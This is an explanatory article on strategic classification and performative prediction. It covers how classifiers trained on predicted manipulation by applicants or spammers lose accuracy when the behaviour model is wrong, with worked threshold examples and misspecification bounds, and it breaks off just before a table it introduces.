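# Training classifiers on anticipated behaviour: how well the defence holds when people and attackers behave differently

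## What does it mean to train a classifier on anticipated behaviour?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, most often two. Banks use classifiers to decide which loans to approve, mail providers to filter spam, and universities to rank applicants. An algorithm usually derives the rule from past cases. Each case has features (such as income, open debts or the words of a message) and a label, which is what the designer wants to predict (such as whether a loan was repaid or a message was spam).

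People who know or guess how a classifier works have a reason to change their features. For example, a loan applicant might close two credit cards before applying, and a spammer might reword a message. One defence is to predict these changes before the classifier goes into use, simulate them on the training data, and pick the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the simulated cases. The study of this defence is called strategic classification. Designers usually have to make the prediction before anyone has reacted to the classifier, and the question is how much accuracy it keeps when people or attackers then behave differently.

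### Why ordinary training fails

The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses from a set of candidate classifiers the one with the lowest average error on the training sample. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) distinguish a classifier's empirical error, which is the share of the sample it gets wrong, from its population error, which is the probability that it gets a fresh case from the same distribution wrong. The designer cares about the population error but can only measure the empirical one. The two are close when the sample is large enough and the set of candidates is not too rich.

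The assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data fails once people react to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave the field its name and its usual model, uses an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so ERM on past pupils would give books a lot of weight. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. The correlation held only while nobody had a reason to inflate the number. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

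Training and deployment data differ in many applications, and statisticians have methods for handling this. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* that this case is unusual because the classifier itself causes the difference. Each candidate classifier would provoke a different reaction, so the designer cannot collect a more representative sample beforehand. In their experiment on data about spammers in a social network, an ordinary linear classifier was 81% accurate when users did not react to it. Its accuracy fell to about 54% when they simulated users' reactions, compared with 50% for guessing.

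### The best response

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant reads it and may then change his features, at a cost. Hardt and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others with an early game between a classifier and an adversary. They also credit Brückner and Scheffer with a 2011 version in which one side commits first and the other replies, as in the game between Jury and Contestant.

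Contestant's reply is the *best response*, the change that brings him the most benefit after subtracting its cost. In symbols, a person with features x who faces a classifier h moves to

Δ(x, h) = the x′ that maximises h(x′) − c(x, x′),

where h(x′) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, x′) is the *manipulation cost*, what it costs to change features from x to x′. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale. So the formula comes down to a simple rule. People whom the classifier already accepts stay where they are. Everyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, makes it if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing.

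The cost of a change can be something other than a payment. In their spam experiment, Hardt and colleagues set it to stand for lost revenue. A spammer can delete the link from a message in a second, but this makes the message worth much less to him, while adding words barely reduces its value. They gave high-cost changes a coefficient of 1 and low-cost changes 0.1, and called the values "rather arbitrary". The form of the cost also affects how hard it is to compute a good classifier. If the cost is the difference between what two states are worth (moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books), they have an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless many other problems thought intractable can also be solved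 efficiently.

A *response model* is the designer's assumption about how people will change their inputs once the classifier is in use. One example is the assumption that people will make a best response under a particular cost function. The *actual response* is the change they actually make.

### Training on predicted responses

The quantity to minimise is now the *strategic risk*, the expected error of a classifier on inputs that have already reacted to it: the probability that h(Δ(x, h)) differs from y. The label y stays that of the original person. Buying books does not make the child a better pupil. *Strategic ERM* is the version for a finite sample. It replaces every training input with the input that the response model predicts, and looks for the h that minimises

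(1/n) Σ 1[h(Δ(xᵢ, h)) ≠ yᵢ],

which is just the share of the n people whom h misjudges after they have moved. The idea of building the response into the training objective goes back to several papers from around 2020; later work often cites Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, who also let people differ in which outcome they prefer and how strongly.

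In a small example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and people who score 5 or more are qualified. Raising a score costs 1 per point and acceptance is worth 2, so anyone can gain from adding up to b = 2 points if that gets them accepted. The classifier accepts everyone whose score is at or above a bar. One round of training runs as follows.

1. Propose a classifier. Ordinary ERM would put the bar at 5, so start there.
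2. Compute each person's predicted response. Everyone between 3 and 5 climbs to exactly 5. The rest stay put.
3. Measure the error on the moved scores. The people who started between 3 and 5 now pass without being qualified, and they make up 20% of the population.
4. Update. The errors are all wrongful acceptances, so raise the bar and go back to step 2.

With the bar at 6, the error is 10%, because people between 4 and 5 are unqualified but can reach it. At 7, only the qualified can reach the bar, and all of them can, so the error is zero. At 8, the error is 10% again, because people between 5 and 6 are qualified but can't reach the bar. Training therefore stops at 7. In each round, the bar determines both how people move and who passes after they have moved.

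With one feature, the designer can try every possible bar, but training a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights relies on gradients. The algorithm works out how the error changes when each weight changes slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Best responses interfere with this because they can change abruptly. A person just out of reach of the bar does nothing, but if the bar drops slightly, she moves all the way up to it.

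Levanon and Rosenfeld got round the problem by replacing the hard accept-or-reject step with a smooth S-shaped curve, whose steepness they can set. They chose a curve that is the sum of a convex and a concave part, so that an established procedure could find a local maximum by solving a series of easier, concave problems. That maximum stands in for the best response. They then put the last of the concave problems inside the model as a layer, using software that returns both the solution and its derivative with respect to the classifier's weights. The gradient then accounts for how people's moves change when the classifier changes, and training runs end to end.

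On the spam data this brought accuracy back to about 80%, almost as high as when nobody moves. This result shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't test the method against real spammers, because Levanon and Rosenfeld generated the test moves from the same formula and costs they used in training.

Their method requires the score to be linear in the features that people can change, though it can be arbitrarily complex in the others. In a test on company finances, firms could manipulate only the final period's figures, so a recurrent neural network could process the earlier ones.

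### Classifiers with curved boundaries

Anticipated behaviour is easy to handle with a linear classifier. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, explain that when cost is ordinary distance, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, straight towards the boundary, which has the effect of shifting the whole boundary by a fixed amount. Shifting it back by the same amount, as with the bar at 7, fully offsets this.

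When the boundary is curved, people move in different directions, and some boundaries become impossible to achieve with any classifier. Suppose that people can move two points up or down and that only those between 5 and 6 deserve acceptance. A classifier that accepts even a single score in that range will draw in everyone within two points on either side, a band four points wide, so no classifier can accept only the people between 5 and 6. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld analyse general shapes and conclude that neural networks, which can normally approximate any boundary, lose that ability once people react.

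The best response is also hard to compute. According to Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, an exact solution is intractable in general as of June 2026, so designers approximate it. Their approximation searches directly for the lowest-cost change that crosses the boundary at a cost below 2. On a standard credit dataset and a small neural network, it found that 20.9% of people could game the classifier, compared with 5.0% for an older gradient-based method. Both methods discard any move that fails or exceeds the cost limit, so everyone they count could game the classifier under the model, and the higher figure is closer to the true share. However, the older method found more people on one of nine datasets. Training with the new approximation, and with a gradient that tracks how responses shift, gave the best accuracy on six of the nine and tied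 with plain ERM on another. The gains were mostly a few percentage points, and the experiments covered only linear models and small networks.

### Agents who want acceptance, attackers who want errors

Adversarial training developed separately, mainly in image recognition, but its formal description looks similar. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also starts from ERM and alters the training inputs. The designer fixes a set of allowed changes, such as those too small for a viewer to notice. For each training image, a simulated attacker picks the allowed change that *maximises the classifier's loss*, and the algorithm then adjusts the classifier to minimise the loss on the altered images.

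So the attacker wants any error, while the strategic agent wants acceptance. These goals coincide for unqualified applicants but conflict for qualified ones, who want the same decision as the designer and will work to get it. The bar at 7 makes no errors only because people between 5 and 7 can be counted on to move up to it.

In the same example, a worst-case attacker can shift any score by two points in either direction. He pushes unqualified people up and qualified people down. With the bar at 5, he causes an error for everyone between 3 and 7, which is 40% of the population. Moving the bar does not help. At 7, for example, he can cause everyone between 5 and 9 to be wrongly rejected, which is also 40%. Against strategic applicants who can shift their scores by the same amount, the designer could eliminate errors entirely.

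Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, treat the attacker as a special case of the strategic agent, one whose benefit equals the classifier's error. Adversarial training therefore has a response model, made up of the set of allowed changes and the attacker's motive, though its literature seldom uses the term. They also measured how much accuracy is lost by training against an attacker who is absent. On CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, an adversarially trained network classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.1% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

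### Three gaps between training and use

A classifier that does well on simulated responses during training can still fail in use, for three largely unrelated reasons.

One is the gap between sample and population. The training cases may be too few, or unrepresentative by chance. More cases usually help, but Filmus and colleagues show that reactions to the classifier can make this gap worse. They construct a set of classifiers on the number line that is about as easy to learn as such a set can be, and prove that once every point may move by a fixed distance, no amount of data guarantees a good choice. This construction is artificial. They also prove that learning remains possible if both the classifiers and the possible moves can be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, as common neural networks can.

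Another gap is between the *solver and the true best response*, because the algorithm that computes people's moves may miss some. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) trained a small neural network on credit data against the older gradient-based response, then tested it against their better approximation. Its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than that of a network trained with no defence. Better algorithms and more computing time narrow this gap.

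The third gap is between the *response model and the actual response*, and it is the one that matters for the rest of the argument. People may find it harder or easier to respond than the designer assumed, want different things, or not bother to respond. *Misspecification* is the part of this gap that more data of the same kind will not close. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) formally separates it from the error due to a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. In the score example, a designer could collect ten million scores from before there was a bar and still learn nothing about b.

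Much of the theory assumes that the designer knows exactly how people will respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, object that this takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law, since the real difficulty for policymakers is that they do not know. The most obvious thing to get wrong is the cost function, and in bad cases even a tiny mistake in it is ruinous. Other assumptions of the standard model can also be wrong. It assumes that people know the classifier exactly, whereas *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) considers cautious users who are unsure which classifier they will face and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. It also assumes that people's actions change only how they appear to the classifier. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), some of these actions also make people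 better qualified, as when an applicant studies for a test, and a designer who treats that as manipulation will reject people who have earned acceptance.

### Over-defence and under-defence

The designer who assumed b = 2 set the bar at 7. The table compares the share of people this designer misjudges, for different values of the real b, with the share misjudged by a designer who left the bar at 5.

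| Points people really add | Bar at 7 (assumes b = 2) | Bar at 5 (no defence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20%, wrongly rejected | 0% |
| 1 | 10%, wrongly rejected | 10%, wrongly accepted |
| 2 | 0% | 20%, wrongly accepted |
| 3 | 10%, wrongly accepted | 30%, wrongly accepted |

If people can add only one point, qualified people who start between 5 and 6 fall short. If nobody adds any points, all those between 5 and 7 do. These errors are *over-defence*. They come from guarding against changes that people do not make, and they are usually wrongful rejections. If people can add three points, unqualified people who start between 4 and 5 get in. These errors are *under-defence*. They come from changes that are larger than, or different from, those the designer guarded against, and they are usually wrongful acceptances.

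In the first row, a defence against manipulation that never happens misjudges 20% of people, as many as having no defence when manipulation does happen. If only some people raise their scores by two points, the bar at 7 misjudges fewer people than the bar at 5 only when more than half of them do so. The kind of harm also differs, because a bank with no defence gives unqualified applicants loans they may not repay, while a bank with an unneeded defence turns away honest applicants who did not know they had to inflate their scores to be approved. Even when the designer is right about b, everyone whose score starts between 5 and 7 has to spend effort on manipulation to get the loan they already qualified for.

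In the example, the error grows in step with the mistake about b, but this is not guaranteed in general. Levanon and Rosenfeld ran a two-dimensional simulation in which the designer overestimated the cost fourfold, so people could move twice as far as expected. Accuracy was 74%, compared with close to 100% when the designer had the right cost. They also repeated the spam experiment of Hardt and colleagues, who had reported that their algorithm beat an ordinary classifier even with a somewhat wrong cost function. In the rerun, the algorithm assumed a linear cost, while the true cost also had a quadratic part. Its accuracy was about 69% when the quadratic part was close to zero, but dropped quickly to 50% as that part grew, below the 54% of the classifier with no defence.

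In another of their simulations, points could move only along a curve, but the designer's response model ignored the curve. The classifier trained on that model's predictions was right 52% of the time, compared with 89% for one trained as if nobody would move.

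## When is the loss of accuracy in proportion to the error in the behaviour model?

In the example with the bar, each point by which the designer misjudged b added 10 percentage points of error. A designer can hope for little better than this, where a small mistake loses a little accuracy and a larger one loses more. Theorems guarantee that the loss is at most proportional to the mistake, but only when the mistake is measured by how badly the response model misjudges the mix of cases that each possible classifier would face in use. A small error in b or in the cost function is often, but not always, small by this measure.

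### With the right response model

Even a designer who knows exactly how people will respond has only a finite sample to learn from. The number of cases needed depends on how rich the set of candidate classifiers is. The usual measure of richness is the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. Bars on a single score have VC dimension 1, because some bar accepts any given person and another rejects her, but no bar accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Linear classifiers on d features have VC dimension d + 1.

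Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, extend this theory to people who respond. They replace each classifier with its effective classifier, which accepts exactly those people who will get in after moving. If people can add two points, the effective classifier of a bar at 7 is a bar at 5. The movement is already built into the effective classifier, so the ordinary theorems apply to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, strategic ERM comes within ε of the lowest strategic risk in the set if the number of training cases is of the order of

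(D + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where D is the VC dimension of the effective classifiers. Halving ε takes four times as many cases. Zhang and Conitzer also prove that no other method can manage with fewer, apart from a constant factor. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, where a sample size of the same form is enough even if people want different outcomes, D has the name strategic VC dimension.

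Ordinary ERM has no such guarantee, however large the sample. In a three-state example by Zhang and Conitzer, it picks a classifier that misclassifies half the population, although another classifier would make no errors.

People's reactions can make a set of classifiers less or more expressive. If the cost of a move is the difference between what the two states are worth, anyone who wants to be accepted will move to the accepted state that costs least to reach. Every classifier then acts as a threshold on the worth of people's starting state, and the strategic VC dimension is at most 2. For linear classifiers on d features, *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* gives a dimension of d + 1, the same as when nobody moves, provided everyone faces the same cost and that cost is an ordinary measure of distance. If each person has a different measure of distance, the dimension can be infinite,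 even with two features.

In the construction by Filmus and colleagues mentioned earlier, the dimension is large even though everyone can move equally far. They place n people on a line at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on. For each subset of these people, there is one classifier that accepts only a single point for each member, just above the whole number to her left. The distance above the whole number is different for each subset, so no two classifiers accept the same point, and the VC dimension is 1 before anyone moves. Once everyone can move by a third, each member of the subset can reach her accepted point, and nobody else can reach one. The same classifiers can then produce all 2ⁿ patterns of decisions.

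Such extremes arise only when people have an unlimited choice of moves. If the designer knows which moves each person can make, and nobody has more than k, then learning takes only about log k times as many cases, according to *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024).

For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give a bound that uses a strategic version of the hinge loss, a common stand-in for the error count that also penalises near misses:

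max{0, 1 − y(β·x + u‖β‖*)}.

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), β·x is the score, u is the largest distance that is worth moving, and ‖β‖* is how much the score can rise per unit of distance. The product u‖β‖* is the most that anyone can add to her score, and the formula credits everyone with that amount. With probability at least 1 − δ, the strategic risk is at most the average of this loss over the n training cases plus

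(B(4X + u) + 3√ln(1/δ)) / √n,

where B is an upper limit on ‖β‖* and X on the size of the feature vectors. The bound holds for a whole range of cost functions at once. This might look like protection against a wrong cost function, but the designer still has to compute the training average with the true one.

### Distribution maps

Measuring how wrong a response model is requires something to compare with the truth. The usual framework is performative prediction, which covers predictions that change what they predict. For example, a navigation app can fill an empty road by recommending it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others.

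Its central object is the *distribution map*, which assigns to each classifier θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that θ will face once in use. A response model produces such a map: take the original population, let everyone respond to θ, and record where they end up. The *performative risk*

PR(θ) = the average of the loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

is how badly θ does on the cases that it brings about. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and people change only their features, this is the strategic risk.

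The designer wants the classifier with the lowest performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish it from a *stable* classifier, which is already the best one for the cases it brings about, so retraining on fresh data would not change it. Repeated retraining often ends at a stable classifier, but its performative risk can be higher than the optimum because each round fits the classifier to the current cases without accounting for how a different classifier would change them.

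### The basic bound

Lin and Zrnic study a procedure that they call plug-in performative optimisation:

1. Deploy classifiers chosen at random and record how people respond to them.
2. Choose a family of response models with an adjustable parameter β, such as how far people are willing to move, and fit β to the recorded responses.
3. Treat the fitted model as the truth and compute the classifier with the lowest performative risk under it.

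The true response may not belong to the family. If so, the fit settles on some value β* as the data grow, and even the model with β* is wrong. The *misspecification error* M is the largest gap, over all classifiers the designer might choose, between the true performative risk and the risk that this model predicts. The *statistical error* S is the largest gap between the risks predicted with β* and with the value fitted to the n responses at hand. Lin and Zrnic prove that

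excess risk ≤ 2(M + S).

The designer's estimate of any classifier's risk is off by at most M + S, so the true risk of the chosen classifier is at most its estimated risk plus M + S. Its estimated risk is no higher than that of the best classifier, the one with the lowest true risk, because the designer picked the lowest estimate. The best classifier's estimated risk is at most its true risk plus M + S. The chosen classifier's true risk is therefore at most 2(M + S) higher than the best classifier's. If the computation in step 3 only gets close to the minimum, the remaining gap is added to this bound.

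### An example with a coin

Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A forecaster announces a number t between 0 and 1. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between t and the outcome. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.2t + 0.1t². The forecaster knows that a higher t makes heads more likely but assumes the probability follows a straight line, 0.5 + bt.

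To fit b, the forecaster tries values of t spread evenly between 0 and 1 and records the outcomes. With enough flips, the best-fitting slope is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. The average loss under this model is lowest at t = (1 − b)/(2 − 4b), which is about 0.81. The table compares this choice with three others.

| How the forecaster chooses t | t | True average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the reaction | 0.50 | 0.250 |
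| Retrain until t is stable | 0.68 | 0.216 |
| Fit the straight line | 0.81 | 0.205 |
| Know the true curve | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The wrong model achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement. Its error is largest at t = 1, where it predicts a loss of 0.225 instead of 0.200, so M is 0.025. With unlimited data, the bound on the excess risk is 0.05, but the actual excess is about 0.005, a tenth of that.

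If the squared term is half as large (0.05t²), the bound halves to 0.025, but the actual excess drops to about 0.0001. When the risk is nearly flat around its minimum, a slightly wrong t adds almost nothing to it. The theorem bounds the loss in proportion to the model's error, but the loss itself can shrink much faster.

In other problems, a proportional loss is unavoidable. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study classifiers whose predictions change the labels, as when a pessimistic diagnosis makes a patient's condition worse. An original probability P of a positive label becomes a₁P + a₂ for cases classified as positive and a₃P + a₄ for the rest. The designer knows only an interval for each of the four constants, and the lengths of the intervals add up to ε. With unlimited data from before deployment, a designer who uses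 the midpoints has an excess risk of at most ε. But for any learning method there is a problem in which its excess risk is at least ε/4, with a probability of at least one half. This is because, for some cases, a positive classification can be slightly better at one end of the intervals and a negative one at the other. The data from before deployment are the same in both situations, so whichever classification the designer chooses will be wrong in one of them.

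### If some people are unpredictable

To apply the basic bound, the designer needs some idea of how large M is. The easiest case is a population in which a fraction p behaves arbitrarily and the response model is exactly right about everyone else. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then

PR(θ) = (1 − p) × (risk under the model) + p × (average loss on the unpredictable people).

This differs from the risk under the model by p times the difference between two numbers between 0 and 1. So M is at most p, and with enough data the excess risk is at most 2p. If 5% of applicants do something unexpected, the designer's classifier has an error rate at most 10 percentage points higher than that of the best available one.

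Comparing the two classifiers directly gives a bound of p instead of 2p. The chosen classifier minimises the first term, so it can be worse than the best one only in the second term, which varies by at most p.

The excess risk can also be zero while the classifier does worse than the designer expected. Suppose everyone can add two points, but a tenth of people, spread evenly over the scores, never do. The bar at 7 then misclassifies 2% of the population instead of none, but the excess risk is zero because no other bar does better.

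However, the fitted model has to be right about the predictable majority, and the unpredictable people can distort the fit. In binary classification, Lin and Zrnic use the share of people who end up right at the boundary to estimate how far people will move. In the score example, each point of b brings 10% of the population to the bar. If b is 2 and a tenth of people never move, the designer finds 18% at the bar, concludes that b is 1.8, and sets the bar at 6.8. The error is then 3.6% instead of 2%.

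Even when p is small, the error rate can be high among the people it counts. In the same example, the bar at 7 wrongly rejects every qualified applicant who starts below 7 and doesn't move. Xue and Sun (2024) similarly note in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* that a distribution map describing the whole population can be misspecified for a minority that responds differently. The bound for the population may then be small even though most of the errors fall on one group.

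### Three ways to measure the gap

The case of the unpredictable fraction is an instance of a more general bound based on *total-variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions differ by at most this distance. So if the predicted distribution is within η of the true one for every classifier, the excess risk is at most 2η plus the statistical part. (Lin and Zrnic write 4η, because they allow losses from −1 to 1.)

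This explains why the error grows steadily in the score example. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so a mistake of one point in b puts at most 10% of people in the wrong place, wherever the bar is. The total-variation distance is therefore at most 0.1, and the excess risk is at most 20 percentage points, compared with the actual 10. Lin and Zrnic prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, the total-variation distance is at most the error in b times the highest density of people along the direction of the score. The bound gets worse if many people have nearly the same score, because a small error in b can then misplace many of them.

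Total variation does not depend on how far people are from their predicted positions. If everyone ends up a hundredth of a point away, total variation can still be 1, its maximum. *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, accounts for how far they are, because it is the smallest average distance people must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, the excess risk is at most 2Lη plus the statistical part, where η is now the largest Wasserstein distance over all classifiers.

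Lin and Zrnic apply this version to an omitted feature. Suppose changing any of the classifier's weights shifts the data, but the behaviour model leaves out the effect of one weight. Under their conditions, the Wasserstein error is at most the size of the missing effect times the largest value the weight can take, so leaving out a weak effect does little harm to a smooth prediction.

But the condition on the loss rules out plain accept-or-reject errors, which jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Suppose applicants misread the bar by a hundredth of a point, so that everyone who climbs stops at 6.99 instead of 7. A fifth of the population is 0.01 points away from where the model put them, so the Wasserstein distance is only 0.002. Yet the bar at 7 rejects all of these people, and the error rises from zero to 20%. The total-variation distance is 0.2, so the bound based on it still holds, but it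 allows a large increase in error.

Xue and Sun use a third measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the average, over cases drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of how much more likely the case is in truth than under the model. For a designer who simply optimises under a given distribution map, and losses between 0 and B, they have

excess risk ≤ √2 · B · √(largest KL divergence over all classifiers).

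(They state it for losses between −B and B, for which the constant should be twice as large.) The bound follows from the one for total variation, because total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Because of the square root, a small divergence can still allow a noticeable loss of accuracy. With B = 1, a divergence of 0.005 allows an excess risk of up to 0.1, and halving that limit requires dividing the divergence by four.

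KL divergence suits models that give every outcome some probability. It is infinite if something happens that the model gives zero probability, and best-response models give many outcomes zero probability. With the bar at 7 and b = 2, such a model predicts that nobody ends up between 5 and 7. If one person in a thousand stays at 6, the KL bound does not limit the excess risk at all, while the total-variation bound limits it to 0.2 percentage points.

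### Compared with having no model

A designer could avoid misspecification by not modelling the response at all, and instead deploy a series of classifiers, measure the error of each, and gradually find the best. Lin and Zrnic compare their plug-in procedure with a method of this kind, a bandit algorithm by Jagadeesan and others. The bandit algorithm's excess risk shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the classifier. The plug-in procedure's statistical error shrinks at about 1/√n and depends on the number of parameters in the response model, which can be as low as one, rather than on d.

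With d = 10, the model-free method needs 2,048 times as much data to halve its excess risk, while the plug-in procedure needs about four times as much to halve its statistical error. Ignoring constants, the model-free method needs around 200 trillion observations to get its excess risk down to 0.05. With enough data it is more accurate than the plug-in procedure, since it has no misspecification error, but most designers won't have that much. Lin and Zrnic doubt that the model-free method would do better with a realistic amount of data even if the model were highly misspecified.

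They also ran simulations in which the response model had the wrong cost function. People with five features responded to a scoring rule, and the cost of changing a feature grew with the size of the change to the power 2, 2.5 or 3. The fitted model always assumed a power of 2. When the true power was 2, the plug-in procedure's excess risk quickly went to zero. With 2.5 and 3, the procedure still converged, but to a suboptimal classifier. Naive retraining also got stuck at a suboptimal classifier, and a trial-and-error method without a model improved only slowly. The patterns were similar on data about credit-card customers who could change their education and payment records, though the plug-in procedure was more accurate than naive retraining by a smaller margin.

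In another simulation, the true response had a quadratic part that the linear model left out. The excess risk again fell fast and then levelled off at a value that reflected the size of the omitted part, as the theory predicts. The responses in all of these experiments came from formulas, so the experiments show what happens when a model is wrong in a particular, fairly mild way. They don't show whether real people depart from the models as mildly.

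### What the designer has to know

The bounds measure the model's error at *every* classifier the designer might choose. A model can describe the response to the current classifier perfectly and still be wrong about the response to others. An optimiser tends to pick a classifier whose risk the model underestimates.

The proof uses the model's error at only two classifiers, the chosen one and the truly best one. This doesn't help much in practice, because the designer can check the chosen classifier by deploying it but doesn't know which classifier is best. In the coin example, the forecaster who announces 0.81 expects a loss of 0.208 and gets 0.205. The model therefore seems accurate, and the result gives the forecaster no reason to think that announcing 1 would have been better.

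So the designer has to see responses to a range of classifiers. Xue and Sun describe how much can remain unknown otherwise. Suppose the data shift linearly with the classifier's weights. Each new classifier then reveals the shift only in the direction in which it differs from the earlier ones, so with ten weights the designer needs at least eleven classifiers to determine the shift in every direction. With fewer, very different distribution maps will fit the observations equally well.

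In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) extend the plug-in analysis to several learners at once, such as competing banks, but don't remove this requirement. If one bank raises its standards, more applicants go to the others, so each bank's distribution of applicants depends on all the banks' classifiers. They also derive the limiting distribution of the estimated optimum, which a designer can use to compute confidence intervals. These intervals are for the optimum under the best-fitting model, not the true optimum. In the coin example, they would narrow around 0.81 as the sample grew.

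In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) don't use a specific model of how people respond. They assume little more than that the distribution changes continuously, and base their bounds on the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true, so the classifier looks accurate, while the wider population does the opposite. The more people react, the less can be learned from the sample about everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German labour-market records, where the guarantee weakens as the employment service assigns more job seekers to training on the basis of its predictions. To use these bounds, a designer still has to observe how many people react, but doesn't have to know how they react.

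Exploration also exposes real people to the decisions of every trial classifier, and a random classifier will make many bad ones. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list areas where they consider exploration impractical or unethical, including financial regulation and testing in schools. A designer who gets only one attempt has to guess the cost function. The bounds still hold, but the designer has no responses from which to estimate M, and even a very small error in the cost function can make M large.

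## When can a small error in the behaviour model ruin a classifier?

A designer who has never seen people respond might guess the cost function and treat the guess as correct. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that when the data are the worst possible for that guess, any error in it, however small, can leave the classifier no better than a coin toss. They also prove that when the data form two bell-shaped classes, the damage depends on the size of the error and on which features it affects.

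Both results describe the manipulation cost by a *cost matrix* Σ. In the simplest case it holds one number per feature, and a larger number makes that feature more expensive to change. (Further entries can make a change in one feature affect the cost of changing another.) With ordinary distance, a person who faces a linear classifier with weights β can raise her score by at most

k = u √(βᵀ Σ⁻¹ β),

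where u is her budget, which depends on how much acceptance is worth to her. Once the designer has settled on the weights, k is all that matters about the costs. In the score example it is b, the number of points that people can add.

### Data that defeat the guess

Take any two different cost matrices, and any share ε of up to one half. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that there is a population on which each of the two costs allows a classifier with no errors at all. But every classifier that is perfect under the first cost misjudges a share ε of people under the second, and every classifier that is perfect under the second misjudges a share 1 − ε under the first. (The printed theorem names the same cost twice in its last clause, but the proof establishes this version.)

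They construct the population as follows.

1. Two different cost matrices must disagree, in at least one direction, about how much people can raise their scores. Choose weights β in such a direction, and call the two maximum gains k₁ and k₂, with k₁ the larger.
2. Put all the unqualified people on the plane where the score is −r, and all the qualified people on the parallel plane where it is r. Make r no more than a third of k₁ − k₂. The qualified people are a share ε of the population.
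3. Let each class fill its whole plane. A boundary with any other tilt would cut through the planes and misjudge someone, so the designer can only choose the height of the bar.
4. If people can gain k₁, the bar must be above k₁ − r, the highest score that the unqualified can reach, and no higher than k₁ + r. If they can gain k₂, it must lie between k₂ − r and k₂ + r. These ranges don't overlap.

In the score example, suppose that half of all applicants start at 4.97 and are unqualified, while the other half start at 5.03 and are qualified. If people can add 2 points, any bar above 6.97 and up to 7.03 classifies everyone correctly. If they can add only 1.9, the bar must be above 6.87 and no higher than 6.93. Suppose the designer assumes 1.9 and sets the bar at 6.9. If people can actually add 2, every unqualified applicant reaches 6.97 and passes. If the designer instead assumes 2 and sets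 the bar at 7, but people can add only 1.9, every qualified applicant reaches only 6.93 and fails. Either way, half the decisions are wrong. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same 0.1-point error would lower accuracy by one percentage point.

Training gives no warning of this, because strategic ERM finds a bar with zero simulated error however many applicants are in the sample.

But the theorem's population is constructed to fit the designer's mistake. If the mistake were 0.01 points instead of 0.1, the two classes would have to be ten times closer together. If the population is fixed in advance, a small enough mistake can be harmless. For example, if nobody's score starts within half a point of 5, a designer who adds the assumed b to 5 makes no errors as long as b is off by less than half a point. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that the population doesn't have to match their construction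 exactly, and that the damage decreases smoothly as the population becomes less similar to it.

### Two bell-shaped classes

The other result uses a population that nobody has tailored to the mistake. Half the people are qualified and half are not. Each class has a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and its centre is at distance m from the best boundary. The designer has unlimited data and minimises the strategic risk exactly, but with the wrong cost matrix. The boundary then ends up in the wrong place by some distance e, which is the error in k divided by the length of β. The excess risk is

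Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table evaluates this formula for classes whose centres are 2 standard deviations from the boundary. Even the best classifier then misjudges 2.3% of people.

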